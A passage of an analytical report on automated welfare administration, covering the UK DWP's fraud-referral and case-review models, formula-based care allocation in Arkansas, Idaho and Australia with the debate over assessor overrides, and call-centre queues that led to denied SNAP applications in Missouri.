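| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
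| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people aged 66 and over the first ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and 20 of the 100 are fraudulent. The other 80 applicants are genuine but have to find more evidence. Given the ratios, the model would refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65. About 32 of those would be fraudulent, leaving 248 genuine applicants, about three times as many as in the younger group. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older people and said it would retrain it.

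Nationality is a harder case. With the same starting figures for British applicants, the model refers 227 of every 10,000 requests from foreign nationals, and about 44 of those are fraudulent. The model is fair in the sense that its referrals are correct almost equally often in the two groups, but 183 genuine foreign applicants per 10,000 have to prove they are genuine, compared with 80 British ones. When caseworkers record more fraud in one group, a model generally can't make equally reliable referrals for both groups and also refer the same share of honest applicants in each.

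DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may appear to come from a particular group when nobody in that group made it. This is a good reason not to read the figures as evidence about foreigners' honesty. It also means some genuine applicants have to produce documents because criminals have imitated people like them.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026 without further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that officials showed the IMA classified information and satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, and Amsterdam's first model had no field for nationality either.

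The department's test also missed a problem with couples. It checks only whether two ratios move in the same direction, so it rated the result for couples as "good" because both of their ratios were below one. But the model refers couples nearly as often as single people, and its referrals of couples are only a quarter as likely to be correct. On the same assumptions as before, 79 genuine couples and 80 genuine single applicants would have to find evidence, while the model would catch four fraudulent couples and 20 fraudulent single applicants.

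The figures are more reassuring about illness, since people who reported one were much less likely to have their request referred. The campaign group Foxglove likewise concluded in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that, as far as it could tell, the DWP algorithm it examined did not lead to unfair targeting of disabled people. It suspected that other algorithms did, and it quoted the head of Universal Credit as saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". He was right in the narrow sense that any selection has to treat some claims differently from others. The table shows when this is worthwhile and when it mostly creates work for honest people.

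### Reviews of existing claims

Many more people deal with Targeted Case Review, which DWP started in 2022 to check Universal Credit claims already in payment. By March 2025, its staff and a contractor, TP, had reviewed 1.15 million claims. Software selects most cases using simple rules based on signs of a higher risk of error, and picks some at random.

An agent first reads the claim and may telephone the claimant if she seems likely to struggle. The agent then asks for evidence through the online journal. The claimant has two weeks to upload it, and the department may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. A telephone interview follows. If the agent suspects fraud, the case goes to a separate counter-fraud team.

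In 2024–25, agents found something wrong in 20% of the claims they reviewed, so four out of five people went through the process with a correct claim. DWP had expected agents to find errors in 24%. Its early estimate for the programme's lifetime was around 30%, according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*.

When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, it found errors in 24%, so the targeted reviews appear to have done worse than random selection. The department objects that the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for large ones. This objection is reasonable, and a programme that finds fewer but bigger errors could still be worth having. The objection would be stronger if DWP published how often each exercise finds an error above the same amount.

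The National Audit Office put the savings from Targeted Case Review up to March 2025 at £581 million, against £358 million in costs. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives expected savings of over £1 billion. By either figure, the reviews appear to save more than the department spends on them. TP's reviews cost about £270 each, but neither this nor the £358 million includes the hours that claimants spend on them.

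Those hours will increase. An official told MPs in December 2025 that the Budget had funded another year of reviews and their wider extension to Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners (committee transcript, UK Parliament). For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about whether the process can stay fair as it grows.

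Rules can also select the same person repeatedly, because someone whose circumstances rarely change keeps the features that got her selected. An agency can prevent this by excluding people it has recently checked. DWP is supposed to wait at least six months between reviews. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes what happened to a 64-year-old woman in Bristol when DWP did not wait that long.

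DWP knew that the woman, whom the news service calls Jane, had a history of suicidal thoughts. She attempted suicide during her first review, which lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. A complaints body later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. A second review started less than three months after the first ended. Officials apologised and stopped it, then restarted it in March 2026. A third began in November, again too early. DWP has since told her that there will be no more reviews.

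Nothing in the account suggests that a learned model picked her. The first review did lead to a demand for repayment, so her case was not a simple false positive. But a hit rate treats all reviews as equally burdensome for claimants.

### What counts as a fraud investigation

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister Lilian Greenwood gave none of these figures, replying that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

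IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to help choose Universal Credit claims for review. Staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The two statements are compatible on a close reading. DWP maintains that claim reviews "are not fraud investigations", so a model that selects people for review does not refer them for investigation. Nor does the advances model, because it sends requests to a caseworker who decides whether to pay, not to a fraud investigator. The word "directly" allows for a case to reach the counter-fraud team after an agent has reviewed it.

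The November test is still a change of practice. In December 2024 Andrew Western, then a junior minister, told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select cases for Targeted Case Review. Ten months later the National Audit Office listed four more models in development. Three look for undeclared self-employment earnings, savings or partners, and the fourth helps find and correct errors in existing claims. The November test probably used the fourth model.

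A claimant selected by the new model would presumably go through the ordinary review, with its two-week deadline and the risk of a suspended payment. She would have to find the same bank statements whatever the department calls the process. But the name affects what the public can learn. Spencer asked how often the models are right and got no answer, on the ground that none of them starts a fraud investigation.

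## Who can overrule a tool that sets a person's care?

When a model flags a request for a Universal Credit advance, a caseworker can review the evidence and pay anyway. In some systems that set people's care, nobody has that power. In needs classification, a fixed formula turns an assessor's answers into a level of care or funding, and an assessor who disagrees with the result may have no way to change it.

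### How one answer can cost eight hours

Suppose a care agency scores five everyday tasks: washing, dressing, getting out of bed, eating and using the toilet. Each task scores 0 if the person manages alone, 1 if he needs some help and 2 if someone has to do it for him. The total sets his level of care.

| Total score | Level | Hours of help a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3–5 | 2 | 12 |
| 6–8 | 3 | 20 |
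| 9–10 | 4 | 30 |

A man who can't wash or use the toilet without a carer, and who needs some help with dressing and getting out of bed, scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 and gets 20 hours of care. A year later he tells a new assessor that on a good day he can get out of bed by himself. She scores that task 0, so his total falls to 5 and his care is cut by 40%, to 12 hours. The task takes a carer ten minutes on bad mornings. If he had started with a score of 8, the same answer would not have reduced his hours.

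Under Universal Credit's taper, a small change in wages makes a small change in the award, but in a formula with levels, most changes in the answers have no effect and a few have a very large one.

To dispute the cut, the man has to know that his answer about getting out of bed changed, that it was worth a point, and that he was at the boundary between two levels. He can't learn any of this from a letter that gives only his new level. The formula also leaves out whether he lives alone or falls at night, both of which an assessor could find out by visiting him at home.

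### Arkansas: hours that nurses could not explain

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays carers to help disabled and elderly people live at home. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to set each person's hours of care. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with a formula designed by interRAI, an international network of health researchers. Nurses now asked more than 280 questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

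Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, wash and eat, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The formula reduced this to 32, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, represented Dobbs and others whose care hours had fallen. He had to work out the formula before he could argue about it. He found that a person's hours could depend on how an assessor understood a single question. One assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee because the foot was missing.

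The lawsuits also exposed mistakes that no claimant could have found from a letter. The company that wrote the software had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. It had also mishandled diabetes. The nurses had entered the right answers and the designers had published a reasonable formula, but the software did not follow it.

A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters did not explain the cuts properly. In a separate case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, state judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from applying the formula to the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 Griffen barred the formula altogether because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. Because the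 ruling was about procedure, the state could still adopt another formula by the correct steps, and it moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

### Idaho: a budget formula built on discarded records

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After the state changed its method in 2011, many of them received letters saying that their budgets had fallen, but not why. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked to see the formula. The state refused, calling it a trade secret, and the ACLU had to go to court to get the formula, which was an Excel spreadsheet.

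The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012 and became a class action for about 4,000 people. The ACLU hired experts to examine the spreadsheet. They found that the state had based the formula on records of past spending, but had thrown out about two-thirds of those records because they were incomplete or contained errors.

Discarding bad records can make a formula worse if the people in them differ from everyone else. Suppose people with complicated needs deal with more care providers, and so have more gaps in their files. Removing those files leaves mostly people with simple needs, and a formula fitted to them will predict too little spending for people with complicated needs, even if every remaining record is accurate.

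In March 2016 the federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated claimants' right to due process. The state then agreed in a settlement to replace the formula.

Winmill's ruling in Idaho went further than Griffen's in Arkansas because Winmill examined whether the formula worked. But in both states the claimants got an explanation only by suing, which took a lawyer willing to spend years on the case and, in Idaho, a team of experts as well. That learning cost is beyond almost any individual, let alone someone who has just lost the carer who helps her out of bed.

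### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia introduced a national system of this kind on 1 November 2025. Its Support at Home programme pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and other help for older people who want to stay in their homes. An assessor records a person's answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns her one of eight ongoing funding levels, directs her to a programme of basic help, or finds her ineligible. At launch, the levels were worth between about A$11,000 and A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm sets her priority in the queue for funding.

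The health department insists that this is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence, HelloCare (2025) reports. Emails and talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law outline the rules. The classification algorithm's three layers assess, in order, what the person can do, how well her needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make her situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities.

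The published Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from data). A claimant who read the rules closely could therefore follow most of the steps but could not complete the calculation.

### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025, guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result. HelloCare notes that the software had buttons for overriding a result, which suggests its designers expected people to use them.

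The department published a new edition of the assessors' manual on 31 October, the day before the programme began. From then on, assessors could depart from the tool's result only to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They could not move someone from one ongoing level to another. The department gave the example of a change from level 3 to level 4, which was worth nearly A$8,000 a year at the launch rates.

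The talking points told managers to expect questions about whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. They could not, but they should consider using culturally appropriate tests within the form. If an assessor overrode a result anyway, the software would prompt them for a reason, and the department would monitor such cases and raise them with the assessor's employer. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone got used to the new law.

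In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), an opposition senator on the committee that examines rules of this kind, disputed the legal basis for the ban on overriding the tool. He pointed out that the user guide cites rule 81-10 for the ban, but the rule does not mention overriding. He also said that nobody had suggested to his committee that guidelines would prevent it.

The department says the rule does not need to mention the override. The Aged Care Act requires officials to decide a person's level by the criteria in the rules, and the rules define exactly who belongs in each level. If the criteria settle every case, officials have nothing left to decide. Both accounts can be correct, which may explain how Parliament removed the override without noticing. Someone reading rule 81-10 would see a list of criteria, and would need to know how assessors worked to realise that it removed their judgement.

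### The case for consistency, and the evidence behind it

The department argued that the tool gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. It also denied that assessors had stopped using their judgement. They still decide which answers to record, and they can use any of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for memory or mobility, when a person's condition calls for them.

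The talking points repeatedly mention that the algorithm rests on data from more than 22,000 assessments, which come from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The firm's report, among the released documents, was more cautious than the talking points.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the formula, and its scope excluded whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It advised that a system meant to set funding should first run for a time without affecting anyone's money.

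The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of people in the trial, or about 660, had completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry reasonably thought this was probably because most of the others had not met the criteria for taking them, but any weight the formula gives to those scales would still depend on a few hundred people. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, including one designed for Aboriginal people. The culturally appropriate tests that the department later offered in place of an override had therefore been tested less than the headline figure suggests.

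Aged Care Guide (2026) reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. The department used the answers from the 22,000 assessments in 2023 to build the formula, so those assessments trialled the questions but not the results. To test the formula, the department would have needed to compare the levels it produced with what experienced assessors recommended, or with how people fared at each level.

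An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite notes that no study has measured how well such combined assessments predict the services people need, and warns that the errors of the 11 validated tests compound when an algorithm combines them. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). That overstates the danger, since few people take every test, many errors would leave the level unchanged, and some errors cancel out. But the calculation shows why a department can't establish that its algorithm is accurate just by showing that each test is accurate.

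### Complaints and reviews

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, so they have a reason to notice results that are too low but not ones that are too high. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has no such interest, and their *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the features of the programme that "all too often" speed up older people's decline.

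An older person who disagrees with her level can ask the department in writing to reconsider it. At launch, she had 28 days from receiving the decision to do this, while an official who noticed an error in the assessment had 42 days to request a correction. The department therefore gave the official two weeks longer than a frail person who might not understand the decision letter.

Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers decided 224 of them, upholding 92 decisions and changing or setting aside 132 (59%). Of the remaining requests, 215 were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing.

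People are more likely to ask for a review when their result looks wrong, and the great majority never ask, so the 59% does not show how often the tool is wrong. It is still a high rate, given that the reviewers presumably had to follow the same rules as everyone else. If so, they could correct a wrong answer in the form but could not help someone whose answers were right but whose level was too low. The withdrawals are harder to interpret because some people may have got what they wanted another way, while others may have given up, moved into residential care or died.

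The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed some of the wrong results on what assessors entered. It objects that the department holds assessors responsible for the tool's mistakes while forbidding them to correct those mistakes. The department may well be right about some cases, as the Arkansas amputee shows, but errors in the answers people enter are also a reason to let a person correct the result.

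A person's place in the queue matters as much as their level of care. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, everyone the tool had classed as urgent received funding within a month, while people with medium priority waited five to six months and those with standard priority waited seven to eight. These waits were up to about three months shorter than before, but a wrong priority could still delay someone's funding by half a year. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) describes a man who was assessed as low priority before he died. By then, the government had started a rapid review of the algorithm with little publicity.

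### The bill to restore the override

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors overturn a result when they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The bill would also require the department to explain in each notice how it had used the tool, and give anyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The explanation would reduce the effort every claimant needs to learn how the tool was used, including claimants whose assessors agreed with it.

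The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock had co-sponsored it. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) argued that the algorithm consistently placed people too low, including some with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body. Someone with the disease may still manage many tasks on the day of the assessment but be unable to do them within months.

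Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising to develop the government's own way of bringing a person into disputed cases. Labor moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority.

Labor argued that broad discretion would be unfair and would slow people's access to care. Senator Anita Green called the power in the bill "unfettered". The government preferred to let certain results go to the System Governor (the Aged Care Act's title for the head of the department), who could change them in extenuating circumstances. This keeps the decision with the organisation that runs the tool rather than the person who met the claimant.

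### The Ombudsman's finding

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had been investigating the automated aged care assessments. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, the Australian Human Rights Commission had called human oversight, transparency and review essential for protecting older people. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, had compared the system to Robodebt.

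EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the report, which came out on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers led to results. On the legal question Scarr had raised, the Ombudsman agreed with the department that the law does not let assessors replace the tool's decisions. The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests.

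The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

Officials seem to have had the first of these in mind before the launch. In an email of 19 October 2025, one of them discussed "Rec 17.1", that recommendation's number in the Royal Commission's report, and wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The Ombudsman said it would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The official meant that someone with the equations could follow the mathematics, while the Ombudsman was describing the position of everyone who did not have the equations.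 The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, more than eleven months after the launch, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that it was enough for an expert to reproduce a result.

In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and an earlier law. The assessments are better evidence than the trial alone, but assessors could still adjust results under the May 2025 guidance. Experience from that time therefore provides little evidence of how the tool works when assessors can't adjust its results.

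The Willcocks comparison is only partly fair. Robodebt raised debts that the law did not allow, whereas here the law requires officials to accept the result. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The finding of unreasonable administration is about how the department treats people who may have received a wrong result, however many there are.

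### The November report and the January route

A Senate committee had been examining Support at Home since the week the program began. The terms of reference in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* cover prices, co-payments, hardship and the effects on hospitals. They do not mention the assessment tool, but it came up anyway. Cedar News' *Older Australians frustrated at Support at Home program reassessments* (2026) reported on 24 November that the committee's interim report was due that week. Two days later, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), the committee recommended that clinicians should be able to override the algorithms.

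The government has not accepted this, and only "noted" the Ombudsman's similar recommendation. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

How much work the new route saves older people depends largely on who can start it. If an assessor can refer a case as soon as she sees the result, the older person has nothing extra to do. If the older person has to apply, she must first learn that the route exists and then show that her circumstances are exceptional, which is difficult without knowing how the formula treats everybody else. Requiring exceptional circumstances suits someone whose life does not fit the questions, but if the tool underestimates the needs of most people with a particular disease, their circumstances are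 not exceptional.

### What discretion costs, and what it catches

The government is right that discretion has drawbacks. The Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller student grant because she could sew were using discretion, and Arkansas gave up its nurses' judgement partly because people with similar needs were getting different hours of care. Two assessors can look at the same kitchen and disagree, and one may be more generous to people who are polite or who have a daughter in the room to argue for them. A fixed formula removes these differences at the last step of the decision, which protects people who are bad at asking for help.

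Money is limited too. If assessors raised 100 people from level 3 to level 4, the extra money, about A$800,000 a year, could instead have paid for about 27 other people at level 4. Raising one person's priority also moves someone else down the queue, and if assessors classed most people as urgent, an urgent rating would no longer bring funding within a month. The Senate's bill adds to this pressure because it lets assessors correct results only when the tool has underestimated a need.

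But if the 100 people really needed level 4, the formula was saving that A$800,000 by giving them too little care. Consistent results don't show which of the two cases is true, because a formula that places everyone with the same illness one level too low is also consistent. A person who compares her result with that of a neighbour who has the same illness will find that they match.

Assessors can still use discretion when overrides are banned. An assessor who knows that a 0 for getting out of bed will cut a man's care by eight hours can ask the question again, or decide that his bad mornings count. She may be right, but nobody will see that she did it, and a stricter colleague will record the 0. Favouritism and inconsistency would then be in the answers, where they are hardest to detect.

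An open override leaves a record, and the Australian software already prompts for a reason when someone uses the button. With those reasons, the department could find assessors who override far more often than their colleagues, and conditions for which nearly every assessor rejects the tool's result. Those conditions would show where to repair the formula. The department says that it monitors the algorithm's results, but it has told assessors not to record their disagreement, which is one of the most useful things it could monitor.

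Letting assessors override the tool, with written reasons and regular checks, therefore seems better than either banning overrides or restoring the freedom Arkansas nurses once had. It would not catch every error, since officials sometimes accept a result they are free to change. The cost is uncertain because nobody has published how often assessors think the tool is wrong.

The same dispute has arisen over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment, and critics' fears of "robo-planning". Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to change the budgets. These budgets are much like the yearly ones in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and many recipients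 are young enough to depend on the formula for decades.

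## What if the automated channel is the only way to claim?

An older Australian who disputes her level of care has at least met an assessor. Many other claimants have to apply online or by phone, and if they can't get through, nobody assesses their claim. The agency may record a refusal, or it may never learn that they tried.

### Which tasks move, and to whom

Denmark requires people to apply for many benefits online. Researchers observed and interviewed single mothers there who were applying after a divorce or separation. The mothers had to learn tasks that caseworkers used to do, and to supply information in the formats the software required. Other work disappeared, because the websites explained the benefits and some data passed automatically from existing records into the application. Applying online was also anonymous, which may spare people the shame of asking an official for money.

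Automatic data transfer helps most when a person's records match her current circumstances. If a mother's husband moved out last week but the register still lists him at her address, she has to notice the mistake and find out how to correct it, which a caseworker might have done for her.

Some of the work of claiming falls to third parties, such as security guards and brokers. Rydén and de Andrade (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service*, interviewed twelve applicants at welfare offices in Norway and twelve in Brazil. Norwegian offices sent visitors to self-service stations. When no official was free to help, people turned to other visitors, security guards and the researcher observing them. Some gave up and left. In Brazil, where the social security institute had restricted office visits in 2019, one person rang twenty times to book an appointment because the system kept failing.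 A broker at a Brazilian office described helping applicants as charity, but applicants who were awarded the benefit had to pay a tithe to the church.

| Task | At a staffed office | With compulsory self-service |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the benefit | Official | Website, plus anyone who helps the claimant understand it |
| Completing the application in the right format | Caseworker, using the claimant's answers | Claimant, relative, friend or paid broker |
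| Copying facts the state already holds | Claimant or caseworker | Software, if the records are linked |
| Helping someone who is stuck | Official | Relatives, friends, other visitors or security guards |

The findings are preliminary, and because the interviews took place in offices, they leave out everyone who applied from home without trouble. But the interviews show why counting online applications is a poor way to measure who can use the system. The agency sees a completed form whether the claimant filled it in herself or promised a broker part of her benefit to do it.

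### A required interview and a busy phone line

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, requires an interview before a state approves an application and again at each renewal. Federal rules normally make the state schedule the interview, but Missouri's Department of Social Services had a waiver that let it send applicants a letter telling them to call within five days instead. If no interview took place within 30 days, the department's software denied the application, no matter how often the person had called. This is a procedural denial, meaning the application is refused because a step is missing, not because the person is ineligible.

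In *Holmes et al v. Knodell*, the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri examined how this worked in practice. In July 2023, callers waited over fifty minutes on average to speak to someone, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Once the queue passed a set length, the system estimated the caller's wait, added two hours, and ended the call if that total ran past the 6 p.m. closing time. If the estimated wait was two hours, for example, anyone who called after 2 p.m. heard a recording and was disconnected. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue.

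The alternatives mostly led back to the same queue. The phone system offered appointments only to callers who had already got into the queue. The whole state shared fifteen phone slots an hour, which people could also book for other business. The department's automatic dialler called most applicants just once, and it never called back anyone who pressed 2 to say it was a bad time for a call of twenty to thirty minutes.

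Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, could not get an application form by phone, so she paid a relative to drive her to an office. She asked for an interview there, but staff told her to wait for a call. When she rang the interview line, there were 472 people ahead of her, and she waited two hours without reaching anyone. When she tried again the next day, there were 692 people ahead of her. Denise Davis often waited two or three hours, until fewer than a hundred people were ahead of her, and then heard a message that there were too many calls. She tried the online chat twice, and it sent her to the call centre. The department denied both women's applications, although it did not dispute that they were eligible.

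The court's order is inconsistent about how many applications the state denied because of missed interviews. In one place the court states that missed interviews caused over half of all denials in July 2023, and in another that they led to the denial of half of all applications in one month of that year. If 100 people apply and the state turns down 60, the first figure means about 30 people and the second means 50. The number is large either way, and according to the order, the state denied almost 60,000 applications and renewals for this reason in 2023.

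Judge Douglas Harpool ruled against Missouri on 9 May 2024. American courts treat benefits that people are legally entitled to as a kind of property, so a state needs a fair procedure to withhold them. Harpool weighed the importance of food to the applicants, the risk of wrongly refusing them, and the state's interest in its resources. He had trouble believing that Missouri lacked the money, since the federal government pays for all of the benefits and at least half of the administration, and the state had cut taxes while the problem continued. He ruled that denying everyone on the thirtieth day, whatever they had done to get an interview, was arbitrary and violated due process. He also found that Missouri had broken food assistance and disability law. Another of the claimants, Andrew Dallas, has epilepsy and wrote "Please help!" on a form, but nobody helped him with his paperwork.

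At first Harpool ordered only monthly reports and a plan. A year later he found that the state had made "no progress" and that people "have gone hungry", KCUR (2025) reported. In March 2025 the average wait on the interview line was still almost fifty minutes, and the system turned away 50,488 calls, according to NCLEJ's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program* (2025), a press release from the claimants' lawyers. The new order gave the department 60 days to bring average waits down to 20 minutes or less for 90% of callers, and to cut denials for missed interviews to at most 20% of applications. The department also had to stop denying people who had made reasonable attempts to complete an interview.

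### Why the queue feeds itself

The department estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. According to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), it probably used Erlang-A, a standard formula for call centres. Erlang-A assumes that each caller has limited patience and that anyone who hangs up never calls back, so abandoned calls shorten the queue. This may suit a shop, whose customers can buy elsewhere, but someone who needs food assistance in Missouri has nowhere else to apply and rings again.

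A simplified calculation shows the difference. Let *a* be the share of calls that people abandon and *r* the share of those people who redial. The total is the new calls plus the repeats:

total calls = new calls + (a × r × total calls)

total calls = new calls ÷ (1 − a × r)

The court's figure for *a*, the share of calls that callers abandon, is 0.32. If we assume that *r*, the share of those callers who ring again, is 0.9, then 1,000 new calls a day become about 1,404, or 40% more. Staff answer 955 of these. Callers abandon the other 449, after which 404 ring again and the remaining 45 give up.

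But *a* can rise above 0.32, because repeat calls lengthen the queue, so more people hang up and redial. Suppose staff absences cut the number of calls answered from 955 to 900 a day. Each day 1,000 new people still start calling, so for the queue to settle, 100 of them have to give up for good. Only one in ten abandoned calls ends that way, so this takes 1,000 abandoned calls a day. The total rises to 1,900 calls, and *a* rises to 0.53. Answering 6% fewer calls has more than doubled the number abandoned. Equally, a small improvement in a badly overloaded centre can prevent many abandoned calls.

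Daw and colleagues' full model divides people who hang up into those who never ring back, those who ring back within hours and those who ring back days later. It also includes callers who reach an official, some of whom have to find a missing document and ring again, while others get the benefit and return months later to renew it. The researchers fitted the model to records from four Missouri call centres, where callers abandoned 54.5% of calls on average. This is higher than the court's figure of 32%, but that figure covers only the interview queue, and some of the four centres also took calls about other programmes. If the abandonment rate in the simplified formula were 54.5% and the redial rate stayed the same, repeat calls would nearly double the total number of calls.

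Erlang-A, the standard formula, can be badly wrong, but not at every centre. For the same target, its staffing estimates were up to 84% lower than the new model's. The largest gap was at the smallest centre, where Erlang-A did not fit the observed waits at all. At a centre with 52 staff, the estimate for bringing the average wait below a minute was 125 people under Erlang-A and 194 under the new model. The estimates differed by less than 10% at the largest centre and were nearly the same at the fourth.

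Hiring is slow, and the department already had trouble keeping staff. Daw and colleagues find that in an overloaded centre, shortening calls has the same proportional effect on waits and denials as adding staff. For Missouri's centre, which had 52 staff and calls of about 22 minutes, they estimate that the state could meet its target of a two-minute wait without new staff if it cut the time per call by 75%, or if it renewed benefits once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving the time per call would be enough. A 75% cut would leave five and a half minutes per call, which seems too short to check a household's income, rent and members accurately. Annual renewal looks more realistic, although it may need a change in federal policy. It would also spare current recipients an interview and its paperwork. Agencies can combine such changes with flexible interview times and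 text reminders, which have raised completion or approval rates in field experiments.

The estimates are better for comparing options than for predicting exact waits. Missouri's data do not show who redials, so the researchers assumed a range of plausible redial rates. The model also cannot show how many attempts a given person needs before someone answers.

Daw and colleagues call the problem "emergent arbitrariness", because congestion, rather than any eligibility rule, determined whether someone got an interview. They contrast it with a Michigan programme that automatically refused food assistance to anyone who matched a list of people with felony warrants, which the state could fix by removing the match. Missouri's queue has no such simple fix, and they share the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's view that agencies have to manage fairness across the whole system. But one part of Missouri's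 problem was an explicit rule. The software denied every application that had no interview by day 30, and the department could have changed that without answering more calls. The court used the phone system's records to reconstruct Davis's attempts to call, and the department could have used the same records to keep an application open when the applicant had rung and failed to get through.

### South Africa's online-only grant

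South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about 8 million people. Since April 2022, regulations have required applicants to apply online, although the country's other means-tested grants also accept applications in person. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes the checks that follow an application.

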